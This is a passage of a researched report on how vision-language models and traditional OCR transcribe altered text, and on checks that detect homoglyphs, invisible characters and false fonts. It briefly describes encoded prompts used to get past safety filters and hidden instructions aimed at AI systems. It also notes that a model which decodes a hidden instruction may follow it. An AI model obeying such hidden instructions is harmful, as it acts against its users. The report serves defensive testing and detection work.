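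*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek-OCR's precision on ordinary English pages with its precision on pages of random letters. The model compresses a page into as few as 64 visual tokens.

| Setting | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, with the fewest visual tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |

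With fewer visual tokens, the model guessed more. It wrote "already" for "ayreadl" and "expected" for "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated". PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, lost only 4.9 points on random letters. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy at high compression comes from hallucination. That seems too strong, since using context to read an unclear word correctly is different from inventing one. But the test shows that little of the spelling survives the strongest compression.

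### The FaithC4 benchmark

Researchers at Amazon tested how models read altered letters that are perfectly legible. Their benchmark FaithC4, introduced in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, has 1,455 single-page documents (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). The researchers altered about 5% of the characters in each document and then rendered the page as an image. In English, "standard" might become "sdanartd" (shuffled letters), "stsndord" (similar letters) or "xkpmewqi" (random letters). The similar letters are ordinary ones that a reader can tell apart, such as "o" for "a", so FaithC4 does not test true homoglyphs.

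Fifteen systems transcribed the pages. The researchers scored them by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words on the page. For seven of the systems, the table shows how many percentage points the rate rose on altered English pages.

| System | Shuffled letters | Similar letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
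| docTR (traditional OCR) | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro (VLM specialised in OCR) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| olmOCR-2-7B (VLM specialised in OCR) | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

The rate rose by up to 6.90 points for general-purpose vision-language models but by less than 0.8 for traditional OCR. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception among the general-purpose models. Its rate rose by at most 0.23 points in English, though by as much as 2.11 in Korean. Most of the general-purpose models were small, but larger models are not necessarily more faithful. In a separate comparison, the error rate on shuffled letters rose by 1.48 points for the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and by 1.44 for the one with 27 billion.

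### How often the models restored the original word

A higher error rate could mean that a model corrected the altered words or that it misread them, so the Amazon researchers counted how often a model's wrong answer was the original word. They write that Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words", but this figure is a share of the model's errors, since their categories add up to 100% without including the altered words that the model copied correctly.

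Multiplying that share by the error rate on altered words gives the proportion of altered words each model restored. These are the results for shuffled English words.

| Model | Altered words transcribed wrongly | Errors that restored the original | Altered words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
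| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

All these models copied the great majority of the altered words faithfully. Most of the additional errors were in unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of the words wrong on clean pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages that also had shuffled words. The average page had 599 words, about 44 of them altered, so the model made roughly two errors in altered words and 16 in the rest. The researchers suspect that these errors and the corrections have a common cause, but did not test this directly.

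*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) also found that VLMs have trouble with unlikely text in older scripts. The researchers rearranged the letters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. At the strongest setting, the share of wrong characters rose by 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points for five VLMs and by 2.5 to 6.1 for two traditional systems. Changing the order of whole words made little difference.

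The researchers caution that the VLMs may have been repairing the text or may just be worse at reading unfamiliar strings. To tell which, they took the models' errors on real Greek pages and checked how probable each wrong word remained without the image. The words olmOCR-2-7B substituted tended to remain probable, which suggests it guessed from context. Qwen3-VL-8B's substitutions depended more on the image, which suggests it misread the page.

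The VLMs also sometimes replaced Greek letters with Latin look-alikes, as in "ΠάULO" for "Παῦλος" (Paul), and the traditional systems occasionally mixed alphabets too. Reading a page as an image can therefore introduce homoglyphs. A letter from the wrong alphabet is weaker evidence of tampering in text transcribed from a scan than in typed text.

### Short words and late layers

To find out where corrections arise, the Amazon researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what the word was. The model restored 4.9% of all the words with shuffled letters and 6.0% of all those with letters replaced by similar ones. It restored none of the words with random letters, which leave no recognisable word to restore. The task was evidently harder than transcribing a page, because the model copied only 69.2% of the shuffled words exactly.

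The model restored 7.6% to 10.0% of shuffled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none with eight or more. Shuffling can change more letters in a long word, leaving less of the original to recognise. The cutoff at eight letters is uncertain because it is based on only 20 restored words.

The researchers also compared the model's internal activations for the original and altered versions of each word. Through layer 12 of 36, the two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. They then diverged, and by the last layer the average similarity was 0.60 for shuffled letters, 0.47 for similar letters and 0.32 for random letters. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of words with the highest similarity at the last layer. The model restored nearly one in five words in that quarter and none in the half with the lowest similarity.

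*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* argues that the model restores a word because the alteration barely changes the word's internal representation. But, as with the spelling probes, activations in the last layer partly reflect what the model is about to write, so the representations may be similar because the model is already about to restore the word. Evidence from an earlier layer, or an experiment that changed the activations, would be more convincing.

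The model also gave more attention to the patches that contained a shuffled word, about twice as much in some early and late layers. The researchers infer that it detects the alteration but fails to act on it. This is plausible, but a model might also give more attention to a word because it is harder to read.

### Telling a model not to correct

The Amazon researchers told two small Qwen models to copy every error exactly. This instruction cut the models' additional errors on altered pages by 30% to 50%, but it caused more errors on clean pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. On pages with shuffled letters, its total error rate fell from 2.33% to 1.73%. Turning on the models' reasoning mode made little further difference because neither wrote any substantial reasoning.

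In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, telling the model to preserve the spelling did not produce consistent copying either. Qwen 3.6 was given this instruction, but it corrected "avejas" and kept "permamentes". The study used 175 page images from microfilm of Uruguayan government documents, mainly from the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985.

On a typical page, the VLMs were more accurate than traditional OCR. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional system. But Qwen's mean error rate was 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

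The VLMs sometimes changed facts by replacing people and countries with others, usually where the text was clearly legible, and by adding names to lists. Where part of a page was unreadable, most models invented words instead of using the marker for illegible text, and different models invented different words. The study gives examples of these errors but does not count them. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) reports similar behaviour with handwriting, including models that corrected or completed what the writer had written.

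### When the text layer is wrong

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a case where the image was more reliable than the text layer. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, wanted to know whether AI tools could convert PDFs faithfully for people who use braille or screen readers. The study compared about 70,000 words from a single 317-page report. The figure in the title is larger because the researchers tested nine tools and ran several of them repeatedly.

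They planned to use the PDF's text layer as the correct version. Gemini Flash 3.5, working from the page images, differed from it in 3.34% of words, but most of the errors turned out to be in the text layer. A faulty ToUnicode map had turned "COVID" into "COvID" and "SUV" into "SUv", among about 175 such errors. The text layer also kept about 478 hyphens from words split across lines. The tools that read the page images got "COVID" and "SUV" right. (The faults that the study itemises number about 660, far fewer than the 2,300 or so differences that the percentage implies, so its breakdown seems incomplete.)

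The researchers attributed only four differences to Gemini. It changed the typing error "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", respelled a Mi'kmaq place name, and turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". After they told it to copy the text character for character, it made zero to two such changes in each of five runs. Gemini did better than the small Qwen models, though the two studies used different documents and measures.

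Other tools made more serious changes. Mistral OCR turned the place name "Portapique" into "Portuguese" in all five runs. Marker, which uses several neural networks, changed "denturist", a real occupation, to "dentist" in all seven runs. Equalify Reflow, which uses Claude to edit the extracted text, once turned "Highway 4" into "Highway 2". ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program, made seven errors, all in accented or non-English characters. It made only one after the researchers set it to recognise French as well as English.

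These counts probably miss some errors, because the DAISY Consortium left out tables and paragraphs shorter than 100 characters. Names and numbers are common there, and context gives little help in reading them.

Whether a correction is an error depends on the purpose. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether text recognition should correct spelling or reproduce it as written. But for someone checking whether a document has been altered, the correction removes the evidence.

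### How well current models see text

Looking for errors in a page is a different task from copying it. In 2025, Liang and Zhang showed models photographs and other images and asked them to find spelling mistakes. GPT-4o flagged only 48.1% of the images that contained a mistake, but nearly all the images it flagged did have one. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 67.8% but raised more false alarms. In a sample of 100 images, people judged 92% correctly. Most of the larger models did better at finding and correcting errors when they first wrote out the text.

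Models have improved a great deal since then, but vision remains a relative weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions.

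Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. That share depends partly on the choice of questions, since Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another November benchmark, the best text-recognition score among the models tested, which included GPT-6 Astra, was 45.3%. Neither benchmark measures how well models copy altered documents, but the results of both suggest that developers should not assume a leading model detects every letter in an image.

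### What each version can reveal

Better vision would not help with a perfect homoglyph, because two contracts that differ only in that letter produce identical pixels.

The table shows what a perfectly accurate reader could learn from each version of a document.

| Alteration | Text layer alone | Page image alone | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "а" in "damages", same shape | Reveals it | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it, but the text layer is enough |
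| Invisible character in "liability" | Reveals it | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it, but the text layer is enough |
| "Maryland" displayed, "Delaware" stored | Gives "Delaware" with no sign of a problem | Gives "Maryland" with no sign of a problem | Reveals the mismatch |
| White text on a white page | Gives the words, but not that they are hidden | Cannot reveal it | Reveals that the words are hidden |
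| "office" extracted as "oce" | Shows that something is wrong | Gives "office" | Reveals which letters are missing |
| "form" typed for "from" | Reveals it through context | Reveals it through context | Adds nothing, because both versions have "form" |

When both versions make sense, only comparing them can reveal a mismatch, but the comparison does not always show which version is right or whether anyone intended the difference. In the DAISY study, a bad font map caused many of the mismatches, and in those cases the page was correct.

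Silent correction makes such a comparison less reliable. In that study, every tool that relied on a large language model at first changed the printed "theme" to "them". The text layer had "theme", so comparing the two would have shown a false mismatch. If the text layer had contained "them", the same correction would have hidden a real mismatch. Models are less likely to alter amounts of money this way, because context seldom makes one number much more likely than another, but they can still misread a digit.

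## Tests and checks that reveal altered text

Testers can find out why a model failed to mention an altered letter by recording what the model received and asking it for more than one kind of answer. Someone who only wants to know whether a document is intact can use ordinary software, which compares characters exactly.

### Testing a model

One test uses pairs of documents that differ only in the alteration. For example, one contract has "damages" in Latin letters, and the other has a Cyrillic "а" in that word. The number of altered letters should vary, because a model that reports the problem when 16 words are altered may miss it when only one is.

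The test also needs many different contracts, because 20 answers about one contract provide much less information than one answer about each of 20 contracts. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow the same principle in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, a study of hidden marks in 40 language varieties. They treat the 24 scripts as independent observations because languages that share a script gave nearly identical results.

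Some of the clean documents should contain legitimate unusual characters, such as a Russian company's name in Cyrillic, an "fi" ligature from a PDF, or the invisible joiner that the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs to display correctly. Otherwise, a model that flagged every unusual character would get a perfect score. Nemecek and colleagues found that ordinary text in 22 of their languages already contained some of the invisible characters they were studying. They also recount a false alarm from April 2025, when an education company reported unusual narrow spaces (U+202F) in long answers from two OpenAI models. People took the spaces for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

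The model receives each document in three separate sessions, because a question about manipulation would prompt it to look for manipulation during the other tasks.

| Prompt | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | "Summarise each clause and list the financial risks." | Reading through and unprompted report |
| Exact copy | "Copy clause 5 character for character." | Whether the altered characters survive in the output |
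| Direct question | "Does this text show signs of manipulation? Quote each affected word and name the characters." | Prompted detection |

The tester also logs the code points that the extraction and clean-up software passed to the model, and notes whether the model received page images. If the log contains a Latin "a" where the file had a Cyrillic one, the extraction failed and the document should not count towards the model's scores. Commercial services often provide no such log, but the exact copy can partly replace it. If the copy contains the Cyrillic letter, the letter reached the model, but if it contains a Latin "a", either the software or the model could have changed it.

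A program should check the copy, because a person could not see the difference. A faithful copy shows that the model can reproduce the character, but not that it recognises the character as Cyrillic.

Tests need to score separately whether a model understands the text despite the altered characters, detects the alteration when asked, and reports it without being asked. When the model is asked directly, its answer counts as detection only if it identifies the altered word and character.

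Automatic scoring can introduce errors, so a person should check a sample of the answers. In Graves's test of hidden messages, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on trivia questions that contained no hidden message fell from 82% to 62% when the model had a programming tool. Graves attributes the fall to wordier answers that the scoring program misjudged.

### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, H, is the share of altered documents that a model flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean documents that it flags. Signal detection theory combines them into one measure of how well the model separates the two groups:

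d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0, and z(0.98) is about 2.05. A model that flags altered and clean documents at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary models, each tested on 100 altered and 100 clean contracts.

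| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Clean contracts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 1.282 − (−0.842) = 2.12 |
| B | 70 | 2 | 0.524 − (−2.054) = 2.58 |
| C | 98 | 96 | 2.054 − 1.751 = 0.30 |

Model C has the highest hit rate but flags almost every contract. Model B misses more alterations than model A, yet it separates altered from clean contracts better. This matters because altered contracts are presumably rare. If 10 contracts in 10,000 were altered, model A would flag 9 of them and about 2,000 clean ones, while model B would flag 7 and about 200 clean ones.

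The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so that 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

The same measure can help explain silent correction. Suppose model A mentions odd characters in 50 of the altered contracts and 2 of the clean ones when it summarises them. Its d′ is then 2.05, almost the same as with the direct question. The direct question made the model more likely to report a problem, but hardly better at telling altered contracts from clean ones.

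If model A instead mentioned odd characters in only 10 altered contracts and 2 clean ones, its d′ would be 0.77. That could mean either that the model's signal was weaker during the summary or that the model detected most of the alterations and mentioned only a few.

### How little five runs establish

In the contract tests, GPT-5.2 reported the alteration in 0 of 5 reviews and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 5. The Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are compatible with such a result. For an observed proportion p in n independent runs, its limits are

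(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is a fixed number, 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 43% |
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

GPT-5.2 could therefore report such an alteration in two out of five reviews on average and still, by chance, have missed it in all five. Sonnet's true rate could be below half. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small samples, gives p = 0.048 for the difference between the models, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. These figures still overstate the strength of the evidence, because they assume independent runs and the tests repeated one contract at temperature 0.

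Graves typically asked 30 questions three times each at temperature 1, giving 90 answers per condition, and reported Wilson intervals. With 90 independent answers, a result of zero would have an upper limit of about 4%. Three answers to the same question are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Tests need as many clean documents as altered ones. In *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, Hellmeier (2025) hid a message in a placeholder text in ten ways, using look-alikes, unusual spaces and invisible characters, then asked six models to answer yes or no to whether the text contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for all ten versions and for the original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only a method that replaces ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, while the small model Teuken 7B detected only one of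 the ten.

The ten correct answers give a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for the hit rate. The original was the only clean text, and it was tested once without a false alarm, which gives an interval of 0% to 79% for the false-alarm rate. The experiment is good evidence that some models from 2025 can detect hidden characters when asked, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they would suspect a clean text.

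Hellmeier also asked the models to extract the hidden message, "Secret Message". None recovered it in full when given only the name of the method. When also given the program's source code, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered it in about half of the cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave some version of "Hello" or "Hello World" seven times. A model can correctly answer "yes" and still be wrong about what is in the text, so the direct question should ask for the words and characters.

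### Scanning code points

The simplest check is a program that lists every character outside an expected set. For an English contract, the set might contain the ASCII characters, curly quotation marks, dashes and a few accented letters. The program would list the Cyrillic "а" in "damages" with its position and official name. It would also find invisible characters and the private-use codes that the Noroboto team used to garble whole contracts.

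Some invisible characters can disguise or hide program code. *Unicode*, a post for the SANS security institute (Ullrich, 2025), describes marks that change the direction in which software displays text, so that a reviewer sees code in a different order from the one the computer processes. It also describes an attack called Glass Worm, which hid code in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between two appearances of a symbol, such as a plain and an emoji version.

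A scan is exact and fast, but it can't show whether a character belongs in the text. It would flag the "Я" in "Toys-Я-Us" as readily as a planted letter. It also misses every alteration made with ordinary characters, such as text stored as "Delaware" but displayed as "Maryland".

A related check looks for words that mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium's method lists the scripts each character can belong to and looks for one that all the characters share. "Damages" with a Cyrillic "а" has no shared script, so it counts as mixed. "Scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes passes because all its letters belong to one script. "Circ1e", with a digit in place of the "l", also passes, because digits belong to every script.

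### Unicode's look-alike table

The Unicode Consortium's table of look-alikes assigns similar characters to a common prototype, and a function called the skeleton applies the table to a string. For text that runs from left to right, the function works as follows:

1. Split accented letters into a letter and its accent.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
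4. Split any accented letters again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. The table replaces Cyrillic "а" with Latin "a", and "m" with "rn", which looks similar in many fonts, so the clean and altered versions of "damages" both have the skeleton "darnages".

The function compares two strings, but a contract usually comes without a second copy to compare it with. A program can instead take the second string from a dictionary or a list of important terms. If a word in the contract has the same skeleton as "liability" but different characters, the program flags it. This method also catches an invisible character inside a word and a "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters, both of which can get past a check for mixed scripts.

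paultendo, in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, describes similarities between sequences, such as "rn" and "m" or "cl" and "d", as outside the table's scope. That is too strong for the first pair, because the table does contain the replacement of "m". paultendo elsewhere mentions an implementation that removes this replacement to reduce false alarms.

The table doesn't cover every look-alike, however. For the contract tests in *The new DDoS*, paultendo used 14 from the Geneva font that the table doesn't match to ordinary letters. They are part of a collection of 793 such pairs. Eleven of the 14 are Latin letters, such as the "ŧ" in "поŧ", so a word altered only with these isn't mixed-script either. A mixed-script check would still flag "поŧ", because its first two letters are Cyrillic.

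Coverage is poorer for some other scripts. Nemecek and colleagues describe the table as sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic characters, and the Unicode Consortium acknowledges that South and Southeast Asian scripts need special attention.

Nemecek and colleagues also measured how much room each defence leaves for hidden marks. They count this room in bits, so a letter with four interchangeable forms can carry two bits (log₂ 4 = 2). In English, a mixed-script check left 94% of the room for substitutions. This doesn't mean the check would miss 94% of alterations, because it catches a Cyrillic "а", and most of the remaining substitutes are wide or mathematical versions of Latin letters, which often look different on the page. NFKC does nearly the opposite, removing 96% of the compatibility variants but keeping 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts.

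Look-alikes are harder to handle in multilingual text. The word "circle" can be written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, and the Unicode Consortium warns that a search for words that can be written in both scripts will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. The Consortium designed its skeleton system for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, and says that nobody should use skeletons to normalise them. Skeletons would also be a poor replacement for a document's text, because they would turn "damages" into "darnages".

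paultendo's program, namespace-guard, offers two ways to replace look-alikes. One changes only words that already contain a Latin letter, which leaves "Москва" (Moscow) intact but misses a word written wholly in look-alikes. The other changes every look-alike, which is suitable for English contracts but would damage Russian text. In paultendo's tests, the second method restored every altered term in 12 versions of the documents. The test favoured the program, because its table includes the same collection of look-alikes that paultendo used to alter the documents.

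### Characters per token

A program can look for the extra tokens in altered text by measuring characters per token. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this measure to detect prompts encoded to get past safety filters. One of its examples is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, which takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

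They tested about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including reversed text and text with digits for letters.

| Tokeniser | Flag text below this many characters per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

Zychlinski and Kainan apparently chose the thresholds on the same prompts they scored, so accuracy on new text may be a little lower. They did not test homoglyphs or invisible characters.

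paultendo's token counts suggest how the method would handle look-alikes. If the clean consulting contract had 4.8 characters per token, like the speech, the version with 16 altered words would have 4.4 and the heavily altered one 0.93. A threshold near 2.9 would catch the second but not the first, and a contract with one Cyrillic letter would be even harder to distinguish from a clean one.

A sliding window can find smaller alterations. Zychlinski and Kainan calculate the ratio for five tokens at a time, so a short encoded passage stands out from the normal text around it. In the toy tokeniser described earlier, replacing the first letter of "assumes" with a Cyrillic "а" lowers the ratio from seven characters per token to 2.3, which a sliding window might detect. But unfamiliar surnames, product codes and long numbers also split into short tokens, so a contract would probably produce many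 false alarms.

The method also needs a different baseline for each language. Chinese and Arabic normally have few characters per token, so clean text in these languages can resemble encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan used a second tokeniser to recognise such scripts, but did not test the method on encoded text in them.

*The new DDoS* recommends comparing a text's token count with its byte count, but the character count is better for finding look-alikes. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" adds bytes as well as tokens, so the ratio of tokens to bytes changes less than the ratio of tokens to characters.

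### Code that the model runs

A model that can run programs can write a short script to print the code point and name of every character outside ASCII, so it doesn't have to identify characters from its tokens. Graves found that models given a tool for running code read invisible characters that they otherwise mostly ignore.

The script must open the original file. If the model copies the text into the script, it may correct the altered word as it copies, and the script will then report that all the letters are Latin. If the script reads text that another program has cleaned, the result describes only the cleaned text.

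The check also creates a security risk, because a model that decodes a hidden instruction may follow it. The script should therefore output the names of the characters and not the decoded message. Graves suggests that developers treat programs that decode invisible characters as suspicious, but a strict version of that rule could block this check too. Developers can avoid the conflict by scanning every document before the model receives it, so that the check also doesn't depend on the model deciding to run it.

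### Tritium's font check

None of these checks detects a font that draws "Maryland" for the stored word "Delaware", because every stored character is normal. Tritium's prototype tests the font itself. It looks up each character of an 80-character sample in the font's character table, draws the glyphs side by side and applies OCR to the image. The sample contains the letters of "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" in lower case and again in capitals, plus the ten digits.

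The program then compares the OCR result with the sample:

accuracy = 1 − edit distance / length

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Suppose a font swaps the shapes of capital "M" and "D". Each letter occurs once in the sample, in "JUMPS" and "DOG", so the OCR returns "JUDPS" and "MOG". The edit distance is 2 and the accuracy is 1 − 2/80 = 0.975. The font fails because Tritium requires an accuracy of exactly 1.0.

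The threshold has to be this strict because one false letter can change a name or an amount, but it also means that a single OCR mistake makes an unaltered font fail. If OCR read each character correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would read all 80 correctly only 92% of the time. Tritium reports a perfect score for one unaltered font, Google's Noto, and a failure for a font with the "M" and "D" swapped. These results show that the check can work, but not how often it raises false alarms.

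The program has to test every font in the file, because a forger may need more than one false font. To make "Delaware" display as "Maryland", for example, the first "e" must look like an "a" and the last like a "d". A simple character table can't give "e" both shapes, so the forger would normally apply at least two false fonts to different letters.

The prototype draws letters one at a time, so it misses false ligature rules. It also misses characters outside the sample, including accented letters, currency signs and punctuation. A font that drew a comma as a full stop would pass, although the swap could change how a reader understood an amount. The program converts both strings to lower case before comparing them, so it would not detect a capital drawn as its lower-case form.

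A font in a PDF can pass the test even when a false ToUnicode map produces the wrong text, because the font's own table can still be correct. Many PDFs also store only the glyphs they use, so an unaltered font may lack some of the sample characters. A practical version would have to test only the characters that occur in the document. Tritium describes the published code as a simple proof of concept that cannot guarantee detection.

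### Comparing the page with the text layer

A more general check is to render the whole document, run OCR on the pages and compare the result with the text layer. This can detect false fonts, false ToUnicode maps and hidden white text. It can also detect text changed by ligature rules if the program renders the document with the document's own fonts. If the program substitutes another font, it will draw the stored "Delaware", and the OCR result will match the text layer.

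Traditional OCR is usually safer than a vision-language model, which sometimes rewrites what is on the page. But OCR also makes mistakes. If it misread 0.5% of the words in an 8,000-word contract, the comparison would list about 40 false differences. Hyphens at line ends and ligatures would add more.

A program can remove many of these differences by normalising both versions before it compares them. It should scan for odd characters first, because normalising could hide a homoglyph or an invisible character. A reviewer can then start with differences in names, dates and amounts, which are hard to check from context.

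### Normalising before matching

In September, Microsoft (2026) published a full account of the phishing messages whose senders split words such as "funding" with U+E0020, an invisible copy of the space. A search for "funding" fails to find the split word.

Microsoft's advice is to "normalize before you match". If a filter first deletes an invisible character that splits a search term, the two halves join and the search succeeds. Ullrich also warns against converting text after a program has checked it, because a harmless-looking character, such as a wide grave accent, can turn into a quotation mark that the check would have blocked.

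Normalisation also deletes evidence. Microsoft found the campaign by searching for invisible characters, originally as a sign of hidden instructions to AI systems. The messages it sampled contained no such instructions, only split words. A system that cleaned each message and discarded the original would have matched "funding" but lost the sign that someone had tried to hide it. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service used to send the messages, told Microsoft that its filters classify a message with invisible characters the same way as the plain version, and also treat heavy use of such characters as suspicious.

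Microsoft's first search raised false alarms on the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain invisible characters. The Welsh flag, for example, consists of a black flag, five invisible letters that spell "gbwls" and an invisible end mark. After Microsoft excluded these flags, most of the remaining matches came from e-mail security systems, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages. The number of matches then stayed low and steady, so the campaign stood out in February.

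The same procedure works for contracts. A program keeps the original file, records any unusual characters and then makes a normalised copy for searching. It should use a look-alike table as well as NFKC, because NFKC alone would leave a Cyrillic "а" in place.

The table below assumes that the document is in English, that the OCR is accurate, and that look-alikes and invisible characters are left in place for the page comparison. A script that a model runs on the original file gives the same results as a code-point scan. Only the meaning of the sentence reveals "form" typed for "from".

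| Alteration | Code-point scan | Skeletons compared with a word list | Characters per token | Tritium's font check | Page compared with text layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "а" in "damages" | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, with a small window | No | Yes |
| "scope" entirely in Cyrillic | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, with a small window | No | Yes |
| "ŧ" for "t" | Yes | Not if the table lacks the pair | Perhaps, with a small window | No | Depends on how the OCR reads "ŧ" |
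| Look-alikes for most letters | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invisible character in "liability" | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, with a small window | No | Yes |
| False font: "Maryland" displayed, "Delaware" stored | No | No | No | Yes, if the false letters are in the sample | Yes |
| False ligature rule in a font | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| False ToUnicode map in a PDF | No | No | No | No | Yes |
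| White text on a white page | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| "office" extracted as "oce" | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| "form" typed for "from" | No | No | No | No | No |
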